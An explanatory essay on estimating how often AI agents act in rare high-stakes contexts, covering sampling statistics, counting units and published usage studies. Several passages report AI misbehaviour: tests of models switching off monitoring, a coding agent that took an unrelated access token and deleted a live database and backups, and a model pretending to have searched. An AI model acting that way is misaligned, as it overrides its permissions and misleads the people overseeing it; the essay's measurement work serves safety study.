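# Estimating how often AI systems are used in rare high-stakes contexts

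## What is being estimated and what records exist

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, editing files, sending messages or making payments. Most of what agents do is routine. For example, a programmer asks for a small change, the agent edits one file, and the programmer checks the result before anything depends on it. But some people give an agent write access to a live database or a company's bank account and leave it to work alone. A *high-stakes context* is a situation in which an AI system acts with little human direction and has permissions that would allow an error or misuse to cause serious or irreversible harm.

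Nobody knows how much AI use happens in rare high-stakes contexts, because nobody observes all AI use. Each AI company can see some of its own traffic but none of its competitors', and a firm that runs a freely available model on its own machines need not show its logs to anyone. Researchers therefore have to infer the amount from samples. They can express it as a *frequency*, the share of all units that are high-stakes, or as a *count*, the number of high-stakes units in a period. A frequency is hard to interpret without its unit, because 1% of users and 1% of tool calls (a tool call is one use of a tool by an agent) can be very different amounts of activity.

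### What the number is for

Developers test AI models before release, partly to learn how often they misbehave. For example, a tester might repeatedly put a model in a situation where it could switch off its monitoring software, and count how often it does. The result is a *propensity rate*, the probability that an AI system misbehaves when it is in a certain kind of context.

A propensity rate depends on the context as much as on the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) illustrates this with two clinical tools that run on the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model, which answers it. The other requires the model to ask about medical history, current medication and allergies before it answers.

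A misbehavior rate averaged over many test contexts can differ from the rate in real use, because the test's designers choose the mix of contexts. *Propensity Inference* (2026) acknowledges that there is "no canonical choice of a sampling distribution", and 75% of its test scenarios had no oversight of the agent's actions. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of unsupervised scenarios and 0.1% of supervised ones. Its average rate on that test mix would be about 0.78%. If only 5% of real use is unsupervised, its rate in real use would be about 0.15%, roughly a fifth of the test average.

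To get from test results to an expected number of misbehaviours, one weights each propensity rate by how often its context occurs:

expected misbehaviours = N × (f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + f₃r₃ + …)

N is the volume of use in the period, each f is the frequency of one kind of context, and each r is the propensity rate in that kind. The frequencies add up to 1. Zhao (2026) explains in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that reliability engineers for ordinary software already use a sum of this form. They call the list of frequencies the *operational profile*. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the method to groups of AI agents. The assessor splits use into kinds of roughly uniform difficulty and estimates the share of each kind from a usage log.

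Suppose a model makes a billion tool calls a year and misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 high-stakes calls. If 1 call in 100,000 is high-stakes, it misbehaves in 10 of 10,000 such calls, and if 1 call in 100 is, it misbehaves in 10,000 of 10 million. More testing would measure the 1-in-1,000 rate more precisely, but it wouldn't narrow this thousandfold difference, which comes entirely from how common high-stakes calls are.

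Software engineers faced a version of this problem long ago. Zhao describes a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running, on average. Fixing 100 of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

For ordinary chat, researchers can measure misbehaviour in real use directly instead of estimating the two factors separately. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new OpenAI model write the next reply, and compared the rate of bad replies with the rate after release. They found, for example, harassing content in 63.4 of every 100,000 replies that GPT-5.4 gave to users. That figure is a total over all contexts, combining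 their frequencies with the model's propensity to misbehave in each.

The approach is weaker for higher-stakes uses. The ChatGPT part of the study leaves out business accounts, the programming interface and the coding agent Codex, where many agents with serious permissions are probably found. Rarity is also a problem. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of 1 million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million; the chance of seeing even one is about 10%. It helps to estimate the propensity rate separately from the frequency of the context, because testers can measure the propensity rate by staging a rare context as often as they like. Only the frequency then has to come from records of real use.

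When a single harmful event would be a disaster, people care more about the chance of at least one than about the expected number. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) computes this chance as 1 minus the product of each query's chance of going well. If each chance of failure is small and failures are independent, the result depends almost entirely on the expected number. An expected 0.1 events a year means about a 10% chance of at least one, and an expected 10 makes one nearly certain. An error in the estimated frequency therefore also causes an error in this probability, at least until the probability gets close to 100%.

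### Samples, bias and random error

The *target population* is all the AI use that someone wants to make a claim about, whether or not anyone recorded it. It might be every tool call by every agent in the world in 2026. The *sample* is the part that researchers examine. The *estimate* is the figure for the population that they compute from the sample. If they examine 10,000 tool calls and find 50 high-stakes ones, their estimate is 0.5%.

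A different sample of 10,000 calls might have contained 43 cases, or 58. This variation between samples is called *random error*, and it shrinks as the sample grows. A *95% confidence interval* expresses its size as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For 50 cases in 10,000 calls, the interval is roughly 0.36% to 0.64%. With a hundred times as many calls and the same share of cases, it is ten times narrower, about 0.49% to 0.51%.

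*Bias* is error in a consistent direction that doesn't shrink as the sample grows. If the companies that leave agents unattended mostly buy from a provider other than the one sampled, the sample will underestimate how common unattended use is. Sampling a million calls will give a precise estimate that is still too low. The confidence interval doesn't reflect this bias because it accounts only for random error.

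### When the sample contains no cases

High-stakes contexts may be so rare that a sample contains none. Such a sample puts an upper bound on their frequency but doesn't show that the frequency is zero.

Let the true frequency be f. One random draw misses with probability 1 − f, and n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Now look for the frequency at which an empty sample would be a 5% fluke:

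(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is very close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n. Any higher frequency would have produced a sample with no cases less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If n draws contain no cases, the frequency is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

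If none of 1,000 tool calls is high-stakes, the true frequency could still be as high as 0.3%. If none of a million is, it could be as high as 3 in a million, which would mean 3,000 high-stakes calls in a year with a billion tool calls.

The rule holds only if the draws are random samples from the target population and independent of each other, and AI usage data often don't meet these conditions. *Missing data as data* illustrates the need for random draws with burglaries: finding none among 99% of a city's residents is much better evidence than finding none among 10%, since the residents not heard from may be the ones with something to report. Independence fails if, for example, 300,000 tool calls come from 300 customers, 1,000 from each, and every customer works either always or never in high-stakes contexts. The sample then has only about 300 independent observations, so the ceiling is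 1% instead of 0.001%, and it applies to the share of customers who always work in high-stakes contexts.

A case is also counted only if someone recognises it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* starts with how thoroughly the investigators looked when a drug trial records no harms. Williams and colleagues allowed for missed cases in their audit of GPT-5.4. Before looking at how the model had behaved in use, they calculated how common a new type of misbehaviour would have to be for the audit to catch it. For their sample of about 700,000 replies, the rule of three would give a threshold of 0.0004%. They assumed instead that the audit would reliably detect a type only once it appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. This gave a threshold of 0.00286%, nearly seven times higher.

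### The records

Researchers have roughly five kinds of record to sample from:

- Logs of a provider's programming interface, through which other companies' software calls the model: Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on 998,481 tool calls.
- Sessions in a provider's own products: Anthropic has also analysed about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people.
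- Public registries of agent tools: Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents.
- Published transcripts: Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 coding sessions, partly from a public dataset and partly from the traffic of Zhang's own organisation, Transluce.
- Surveys: Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports answers from organisations that deploy autonomous agents.

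These records measure different things. Stein can count how often people download a tool but not how often an agent calls it, and one download may lead to a million calls or none. Plumb's main figure is the 56% of respondents who already let some changes to live systems go through on automated checks alone, or are preparing to within a year. That figure combines current practice with plans, and a company counts the same whether it runs one such agent or thousands. A month earlier, the figure was 75%. Company policy can hardly change that fast, so differences between the two groups of respondents probably explain part of the drop.

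Unlike the other five kinds of record, collections of incidents can't be used to estimate frequency because they lack a denominator. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, 121 of them rated as severe. Nobody knows how many agent sessions those reports were drawn from or what fraction of bad sessions people reported.

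### Five places where an estimate can go wrong

It helps to split the gap between an estimate and the truth into five parts.

Researchers must replace "high-stakes" with a *definition* they can check, such as "the agent can make payments without approval", and choose a *unit* to count. *Random* error comes from which units happen to be sampled. *Labelling* error arises when the AI classifier that usually decides which units are high-stakes makes mistakes. *Coverage* error comes from use that had no chance of entering the sample. Stein's comparison of the different records judges that providers probably do not monitor the highest-stakes uses of agents at all, which would make coverage error large. *Extrapolation* error arises when someone applies the estimate to a later period, or to contexts rarer than any the sample could contain.

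The parts add up exactly, as a made-up example shows. Each row below changes one thing from the row above.

| Share of tool calls | Value | Error from this step (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Truly high-stakes, all AI use, next year | 1.00% | |
| Same, under the working definition | 0.80% | Definition and unit: −0.20 |
| Same, in the months on record | 0.50% | Extrapolation: −0.30 |
| Same, in the traffic the provider can see | 0.30% | Coverage: −0.20 |
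| What the classifier would label high-stakes there | 0.90% | Labelling: +0.60 |
| What it labels in a sample of 10,000 | 0.92% | Random error: +0.02 |

The estimate of 0.92% is only 0.08 percentage points from the true value, which falls within the confidence interval of 0.73% to 1.11%. The estimate is this close only by luck. If the researchers fixed their classifier completely, the estimate would drop to about 0.3%, much further from the true value.

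Errors can also partly cancel in real data, as Williams and colleagues found when they separated two sources of error in their forecasts for GPT-5.4, the change in what users asked and the mismatch between simulation and live product. When the two did not cancel, the forecast error could be very large. One misbehaviour, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, was forecast at 1.7 per 100,000 replies but occurred at a rate of 35.2 after release. For a rate of that size in a sample of 700,000, random error is only about 13% either way.

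## What makes a context high-stakes and how it is scored

Before researchers can count high-stakes contexts, they have to turn the definition into questions that a person or a classifier can answer from a log. The definition has five ingredients:

- *Autonomy* is how far the agent decides for itself what to do and how to do it.
- *Permissions* are the actions that its tools, accounts and passwords allow.
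- *Severity* is how much harm an error or misuse of those permissions could cause.
- *Reversibility* is whether anyone could undo the harm.
- *Oversight* is whether a person is in a position to notice a bad action and stop it in time.

A high-stakes context here is one in which an AI agent has high autonomy, little oversight, and permissions that allow severe or irreversible harm. The classification depends on what the agent could do, even if it never does it. An agent that can delete a company's database is in a high-stakes context even while it is only reading files.

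### Cases where the ingredients come apart

The ingredients of a high-stakes context often diverge, so one can't reliably stand in for the rest. Anthropic had its model Claude score agents' tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Calls that automatically sent meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy but only 1.7 for risk, since the worst likely mistake is a wrong reminder. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records on request averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Such an agent does only what someone asks, but if it shows a record to the wrong person, nobody can take the information back.

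An agent's autonomy is also separate from its permissions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, distinguishes an agent's "action-space", which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. For example, an agent that can only use a calculator might run all day without supervision and do little damage, while an agent with access to a bank account might ask before every payment.

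Low autonomy doesn't guarantee oversight. A company could give an agent exact instructions to update a customer database every night, when nobody is watching. People can also supervise an agent without approving each step. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

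The stakes may depend on permissions the owner did not have in mind. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an incident on April 24 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment (a separate copy of a system for testing). It had a problem with its credentials, searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume. Anyone classifying the session by its assigned task would have called it low-stakes, but the company lost its live database and the backups.

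Reversibility also depends on facts outside the tool call. Engineers can often roll back a bad deployment, and they can restore a database if its backups survive, so the harm from the same delete command could range from minor to catastrophic depending on the company. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) nevertheless gives changing live databases and deploying code to live systems as examples of irreversible actions, alongside payments and emails to third parties.

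### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It describes how one agent, with the same model, tools and request (to research the economic impact of generative AI in the United States), would work at five levels of autonomy.

| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | What the user does |
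|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Does the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Shares the tasks and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent | Gives feedback and direction but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Supplies passwords, resolves blockages and signs off on consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Reads the activity log and can only switch the agent off |

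Level 5 clearly counts as little human direction, but level 4 is harder to classify. Whether it is safer than level 5 depends on the agent recognising which actions are consequential and the user thinking before approving them. Feng and colleagues list both as open problems. An agent that fails to recognise a dangerous action will take it without asking, just as a level 5 agent would. Counting level 4 as high-autonomy could therefore change the estimated frequency substantially.

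The "user" in this framework can also be an AI system. An agent that asks another agent for approval is at level 4 even if no person sees the request. The levels don't measure possible harm. A level 5 agent in a sealed simulation can't do much damage, while the framework recommends level 1 for some high-stakes expert work.

### Anthropic's study of 998,481 tool calls

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic tried to measure several of these factors in real use. The study counts any AI system that can act through tools as an agent, even one that does no long-term planning and has little independence. This broad definition allowed Anthropic to study single tool calls, which was convenient because it cannot reliably link the separate requests that a customer's agent makes into one session.

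The researchers drew the calls at random from Anthropic's public API. Claude examined each call in context, including the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far, and scored it for risk and autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that an error would have no consequences, and a 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent appears to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score means that it appears to be operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each.

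The researchers couldn't read the underlying data for privacy reasons, so they checked Claude's labels against internal data where possible. An appendix has the study's full prompts and precise definitions.

These are the clusters that Anthropic chose to illustrate the extremes:

| What the agents did | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hid code for stealing access keys in ordinary-looking software | 6.0 | 8.0 |
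| Moved sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieved patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Responded to fire emergencies | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Deployed bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Tested ways of stealing credentials and gaining privileges | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Traded cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sent meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Watched email and alerted staff to urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |
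| Checked that systems were running properly | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Only the two clusters about stealing keys or credentials have both an average risk above 3 and an average autonomy above 6, and many of their calls were probably security tests.

Anthropic found that 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, though this is probably an overestimate because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible.

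The 0.8% covers only actions that agents took, but whether a context is high-stakes depends on what an agent could do in it. High-stakes contexts could therefore be more common than 0.8%. For example, if an agent with the power to erase a company's records makes 500 calls and erases nothing, all 500 calls belong to a high-stakes context, but none of them adds to the 0.8%. Predicting misbehaviour requires a frequency that includes these occasions, when the agent could have done harm and didn't. High-stakes contexts could also be less common than 0.8%, because the figure includes actions such as emails to customers, which can't be unsent but are mostly harmless.

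### What an average can hide

A cluster with a low average risk may still contain some very dangerous calls. Let m be the average risk score in a cluster, and let p be the share of its calls that score 10. All the other calls score at least 1, so

m ≥ 10p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 9p

and therefore p ≤ (m − 1)/9. For the meeting reminders, with an average of 1.7, up to 7.8% of calls could have the maximum score. For cryptocurrency trading the limit is 13%, and for deploying bug fixes it is 29%.

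The true shares are probably far lower, because a cluster reaches its limit only if every other call in it scores exactly 1. But even a small share can matter a great deal. If one call in 1,000 scores 10 instead of 1, the cluster's average rises by only 0.009, which would usually disappear when Anthropic rounds to one decimal place. The PocketOS deletion would probably have been in a large cluster of routine repairs and left its average almost unchanged. Measuring how common such calls are requires the number of individual calls at each score.

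### How often two features occur together

The percentages for irreversible actions and human involvement describe the same calls, but separately. How many calls are both irreversible and without a human?

If 73% of calls have a human involved, 27% don't. The calls with both features can't outnumber the irreversible ones, so they make up at most 0.8% of the total. They could also make up 0%, because the 73% of calls with a human leave plenty of room for all the irreversible ones. In general, if a share a of calls has one feature and a share b has another, the share with both lies between these limits:

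max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share with both ≤ min(a, b)

The lower limit is above zero only when a and b add up to more than 100%, so that some overlap is unavoidable.

Multiplying the two figures gives the share of calls that are irreversible and lack a human only if the two features are independent, meaning that irreversible calls lack a human as often as other calls do. In that case, the share is 0.27 × 0.8% ≈ 0.22%. The table below shows three possibilities for 100,000 calls, all of which match the published percentages.

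| | No overlap | Independent | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, no human | 0 | 216 | 800 |
| Irreversible, human involved | 800 | 584 | 0 |
| Reversible, no human | 27,000 | 26,784 | 26,200 |
| Reversible, human involved | 72,200 | 72,416 | 73,000 |

So few calls are irreversible that we can infer almost nothing about them from the overall share of calls without a human involved, which is 27%. Among reversible calls, that share is 27.2% if every irreversible call has a human involved and 26.4% if none does.

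The true figure may be below 0.22%. IMDA advises companies to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human checks to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. If companies follow this advice, humans will be involved in irreversible calls more often than in other calls. But the figure could also be higher. Companies often automate customer emails so that nobody has to read each one. Anthropic also found that humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, so if irreversible actions come up mostly in complex work, they will lack a human more often than average. Irreversible calls without a human make up 0.04% of all calls if 5% of irreversible calls lack one, and 0.48% if 60% do.

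A table that splits the calls by both reversibility and human involvement would settle this. Any one of its four cells, combined with the two published percentages, would give the other three. A fuller table would also split the calls by severity and by the agent's permissions, since a call can be irreversible and unsupervised without being dangerous.

A much smaller study shows how much such detail helps. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, inspected the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, a software framework for AI agents. They rated eight as able to take arbitrary actions by running code, seven as working in an unconstrained environment, and seven as never consulting the user. From these totals alone, the number with all three features could be from two to seven. (At most 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 applications lack at least one feature, so at least two have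 all three.) Multiplying the shares gives an estimate of 3.9. The paper also lists each application's ratings, which show that five have all three features.

Even a complete table would not show how much protection the human provides. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that "human in the loop" is not a binary safeguard, since someone who approves every tool call may miss the one consequential call among hundreds. If an agent asks for approval only after it has done something irreversible, the human has no control over the outcome.

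### Moving the threshold by one point

Someone could also turn the risk scores into a frequency by choosing a threshold and counting the calls that reach it. That frequency would depend heavily on the threshold, because high scores are rare.

Suppose that all calls score at least 1, a third score at least 2, a ninth score at least 3, and so on. Then 0.41% of calls score at least 6, 0.14% score at least 7, and 0.046% score at least 8, so moving the high-stakes threshold by one point changes the frequency threefold. In a sample of a million calls, random error in the 0.14% figure would be only about 5% of its value either way. A larger sample would reduce that error, but it wouldn't show whether the threshold should be 6, 7 or 8.

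The factor of three is hypothetical, but the published clusters also show how sensitive the count is to the threshold. Of the ten in the table, one has an average risk of at least 5, three have at least 4, and six have at least 3. Anthropic picked these clusters as extreme examples, so the proportions don't carry over to all traffic, but they suggest no obvious threshold. A definition that also requires a high autonomy score needs a second threshold. If lowering that threshold by one point raised the count by half, and the two scores were independent, lowering both thresholds by a point would multiply the frequency by 4.5 (3 × 1.5).

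Scores can also shift when the model doing the scoring changes. If a newer version of Claude scored every call one point higher, the frequency of calls above a fixed threshold would triple in this example, even though nobody had changed how they used agents. The ranking of calls by risk would stay the same.

### Relative scores or fixed criteria

Anthropic intends its scores for comparisons of this kind. The researchers relied on Claude's general judgement instead of rigid criteria for each level, so that it could consider factors they hadn't anticipated. A checklist of payments, deletions and emails, for example, would have missed the agents that moved reactive chemicals around a laboratory. The researchers accept that, as a result, scores mean more relative to one another than on their own. That is enough for finding the riskiest uses but not for reporting a frequency, because readers can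 learn little from "0.14% of calls score at least 7" unless they know what a 7 means.

Stein used fixed categories instead. One covers "action" tools, which change something outside the agent rather than only reading or analysing information. Action tools grew from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein also used a narrower criterion, whether a package of tools can make payments, and the number of packages that met it rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Classifiers make mistakes with fixed criteria too, but the definition of a payment tool stays the same from year to year.

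Severity is harder to pin down this way. Stein matched tools to occupations and used a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores above 75 count as high-stakes and scores from 50 to 75 as medium. These cut-offs are arbitrary, and Stein warns that the absolute values are "meaningless and imprecise". An occupation can also be more consequential than the tools made for it. Tools for medical work, for instance, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, are a bigger problem, because you can tell little from the tool about what an agent does with it. These tools made up half of downloads by the end of the period.

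People can also disagree about how to apply a fixed criterion. Three researchers rated the AutoGen applications, and Cihon and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.65 for how humans were kept in the loop but only 0.30 for what actions the system could take, partly because developers can add their own tools. The criteria also left some questions about oversight open. For example, Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click.

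Fixed criteria are better for estimating a frequency because other people can apply them and see where they disagree. A usable criterion might be whether an agent can, without a person's approval, spend more than $1,000 or delete data that has no separate backup. Lowering the spending limit to $500 would raise the count, perhaps by a lot, but everyone would know what had changed.

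## Counting by action, session, user or deployment

Even with a fixed criterion, researchers have to choose what to count. A *deployment* is an agent set up with particular instructions, tools and permissions, such as one company's bookkeeping agent. It works in *sessions*, each devoted to one task and made up of tool calls. Sessions vary greatly in length. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that a coding task may involve dozens of file reads and commands, while an agent processing a loan application might make hundreds of calls through several sub-agents.

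If 10 of 1,000 deployments are high-stakes and make 5 calls a day each, and the other 990 make 500 each, high-stakes use is 1% of deployments but only about 0.01% of calls. Counting by session or user gives different figures again. In the table below, each high-stakes deployment has three users and makes its 5 calls in one session, while each ordinary one has two users and runs 20 sessions of 25 calls. Nobody uses more than one deployment.

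| Unit | High-stakes | Total | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 30 | 2,010 | 1.5% |
| Deployments | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Sessions per day | 10 | 19,810 | 0.05% |
| Calls per day | 50 | 495,050 | 0.01% |

All four frequencies are correct. If the high-stakes deployments made 500 calls a day and the ordinary ones made 5, high-stakes use would still be 1% of deployments, but it would be 50% of calls. In general:

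share of calls = share of deployments × (average calls per high-stakes deployment ÷ average calls per deployment)

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives both user and message figures for rare contexts in ChatGPT. It estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.01% of messages contain such signs. For emotional reliance on the chatbot, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The sevenfold gap for psychosis and mania means that users who show signs send, on average, about one message containing them for every seven messages the average user sends in total. Because OpenAI rounded the percentages, the gap could be anything from about fourfold to fifteenfold. For suicidal thinking, OpenAI gives 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but the message figure includes implicit signs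 and the user figure doesn't, so part of that gap comes from the different definitions.

### Sampling calls favours long sessions

When researchers draw calls at random, they pick deployments in proportion to how many calls each one makes. A deployment with 500 calls is a hundred times as likely to supply the next call in the sample as one with 5. Statisticians call this *size-biased sampling*. If a share p(x) of deployments make x calls each, and the average is μ, then the share of calls that come from deployments of that size is

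p\*(x) = x × p(x) ÷ μ

The statistician C. R. Rao, who helped develop the theory, traces it in *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment* (1984) to a 1934 paper by R. A. Fisher on how the method of finding cases affects estimates of their frequency. Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, in *Size bias for one and all* (2013), cite 1943 work by Hansen and Hurwitz for the theory's role in survey sampling.

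One of Rao's examples is a 1966 study of how long tourists stayed in Morocco. The average stay was 17.8 days among 3,000 tourists interviewed in hotels, but 9.0 days among 12,321 interviewed at the border as they left. Officials distrusted the hotel figure and discarded it. Size bias can explain the difference, because someone who stays 20 days is ten times as likely to be in a hotel on a given day as someone who stays two, while everyone leaves the country once.

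The same bias appears when someone samples agents by time. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code (the agent's work between one user message and the next) lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes. If the average turn took 90 seconds, those long turns would make up at least 3% of running time. Anyone who checked which agents were working at a given moment would therefore find long turns at least thirty times as often as their 0.1% share of turns suggests.

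Researchers can undo size bias by weighting each observation by the inverse of its length. Rao shows that the average of 1/x in the size-biased sample equals 1/μ, since the x in the formula above cancels. For the hotel tourists, this would have given an estimate comparable to the border figure. To estimate the share of deployments, researchers give each sampled call a weight of 1/x, where x is the number of calls its deployment made in the period. They then add up the weights of the high-stakes calls and divide by the total weight. Applied to all the calls in the example, this gives

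(50 × 1/5) ÷ (50 × 1/5 + 495,000 × 1/500) = 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1%

Reweighting corrects the bias but leaves a lot of random error. A sample of 10,000 calls from the example would contain one high-stakes call on average. About 36% of such samples would contain none, giving an estimate of zero. With one, the estimate would be about 1%, and with two, about 2%.

Researchers also have to apply the weights to each sampled call, not to each distinct deployment in the sample. If they sample 1% of all calls, a deployment with 5 calls has a 4.9% chance of appearing in the sample, and one with 500 calls has a 99.3% chance. The larger deployment has 100 times as many calls but is only about 20 times as likely to appear, so weighting deployments by 1/x would overcorrect.

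Reweighting a sample of calls can't account for deployments that made no calls. *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010) gives the example of surveyors who dial random numbers to ask how many telephone lines each home has. They reach homes with several lines too often and never reach homes without one. Similarly, an agent that was idle for a month can't appear in a sample of that month's calls, even if its owner has given it access to a bank account.

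### Linking calls into sessions

To calculate the weights, researchers have to know which calls belong to the same session, and Anthropic cannot reliably tell this for its public API. It acknowledges that its sample of tool calls overrepresents deployments with many sequential calls, such as software work with repeated file edits. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls, but if software sessions averaged five times as many calls as other sessions, they would make up only about a sixth of all sessions. Counting by session could raise or lower the share of high-stakes use, depending on whether high-stakes sessions have fewer or more calls than average.

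AI providers have difficulty counting sessions because of how they run their models. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) explains that conventional systems handle each request to a model separately. Other software, which on a public API usually belongs to the customer, calls the model repeatedly, sends the model's tool calls to be run, adds the results to later prompts and determines when the task is finished. The customer therefore knows where a session begins and ends, but the provider sees only a stream of requests. A provider could try to group requests that repeat the same earlier text into sessions, but this would probably miss requests from sub-agents that start with a fresh prompt.

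Weighting by customer may be easier. Anthropic leaves out clusters of calls that come from too few customers, so it evidently has some record of which customer made each call. Weighting by customer would estimate the share of customers with high-stakes use, though one customer may run hundreds of deployments.

Better records would also help. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes OpenTelemetry, a set of shared conventions for recording what agents do, which some companies have begun to adopt. If customers sent session labels with their requests, the provider could link the calls in each session. Anthropic now also offers to run agents for its customers, and this service logs every model call, tool call and result in a session, according to the company's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*. Anthropic can already link sessions in Claude Code. But customers who use these products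 may differ from those who build their own agents on the public API.

Even with perfect logs, it isn't always clear what counts as one session. *TrajectoryDB* (2026), which proposes a database for agent records, describes how an agent's work can branch into a tree of sessions as it creates sub-agents and copies. Suppose an agent hands parts of a task to nine sub-agents and one of them makes a payment. The share of sessions that include a payment is 100% if researchers count the whole tree as one session, but 10% if they count each agent's session separately.

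### Counting people who do something at least once

Companies often report the share of users who did something at least once in a period. If each use has a chance f of being high-stakes and uses are independent, the chance that someone has at least one high-stakes use in n uses is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

This chance rises with activity and with the length of the period, even if f stays the same. With f at 0.1% and ten uses a day, it is 1% in a day, 7% in a week, 26% in a 30-day month and 97% in a year.

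Uses by the same person are often not independent. If 0.1% of people always work in high-stakes contexts and everyone else never does, the share stays at 0.1% however long the period is. OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of weekly users doesn't show whether the same people are counted each week. With a constant user base, the share over a year would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs every week and about 3.6% if different people did each week.

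The same problem arises when converting a share of calls into a share of sessions. Anthropic found that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. If every session had 50 calls and the irreversible ones were scattered at random, 33% of sessions would contain at least one. If the irreversible calls all fell in sessions made up entirely of such calls, 0.8% of sessions would.

The share of users who make at least one high-stakes request also differs from the average of users' own frequencies. Suppose one user makes 2 requests, one of them high-stakes, and another makes 998 ordinary ones. High-stakes requests are 0.1% of all requests, but the average of the two users' frequencies is 25%, and 50% of users made at least one high-stakes request. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses both user measures for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and notes that at-least-once figures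 capture how widely people use it for a task but not how intensively.

Their most striking result is that the share of active users who made at least one request for work estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. They had an AI model estimate how long an experienced person would need, without AI, to do what each request asked. The sample was 0.1% of individual accounts that allowed training on their data.

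This doesn't mean that a quarter of requests were that large. If every user made 20 requests a month, each equally likely to be an eight-hour task, the share of requests that were eight-hour tasks would have risen from about 0.11% to 1.5%. Alternatively, that share could have stayed at 0.11% while the number of monthly requests per user rose from 20 to about 280.

The figures for shorter tasks help separate these explanations. The share of users with at least one request of an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. If all users are alike, the average number of such requests per user is approximately −ln(1 − share). This gives a 2.8-fold rise in one-hour requests per user and a 14-fold rise in eight-hour requests. Eight-hour requests therefore became about five times as common relative to one-hour requests, whereas more activity alone would have raised both by the same factor. The true shift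 could be smaller if users differ greatly in activity, because the heaviest users may already have been making one-hour requests every month.

The time estimates are uncertain. Johnston and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 programming-contest problems and found a correlation of 0.65 between its estimates and the average time of the five fastest solvers. But contest problems take far less than eight hours, so the test provides little evidence of accuracy near the threshold. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact".

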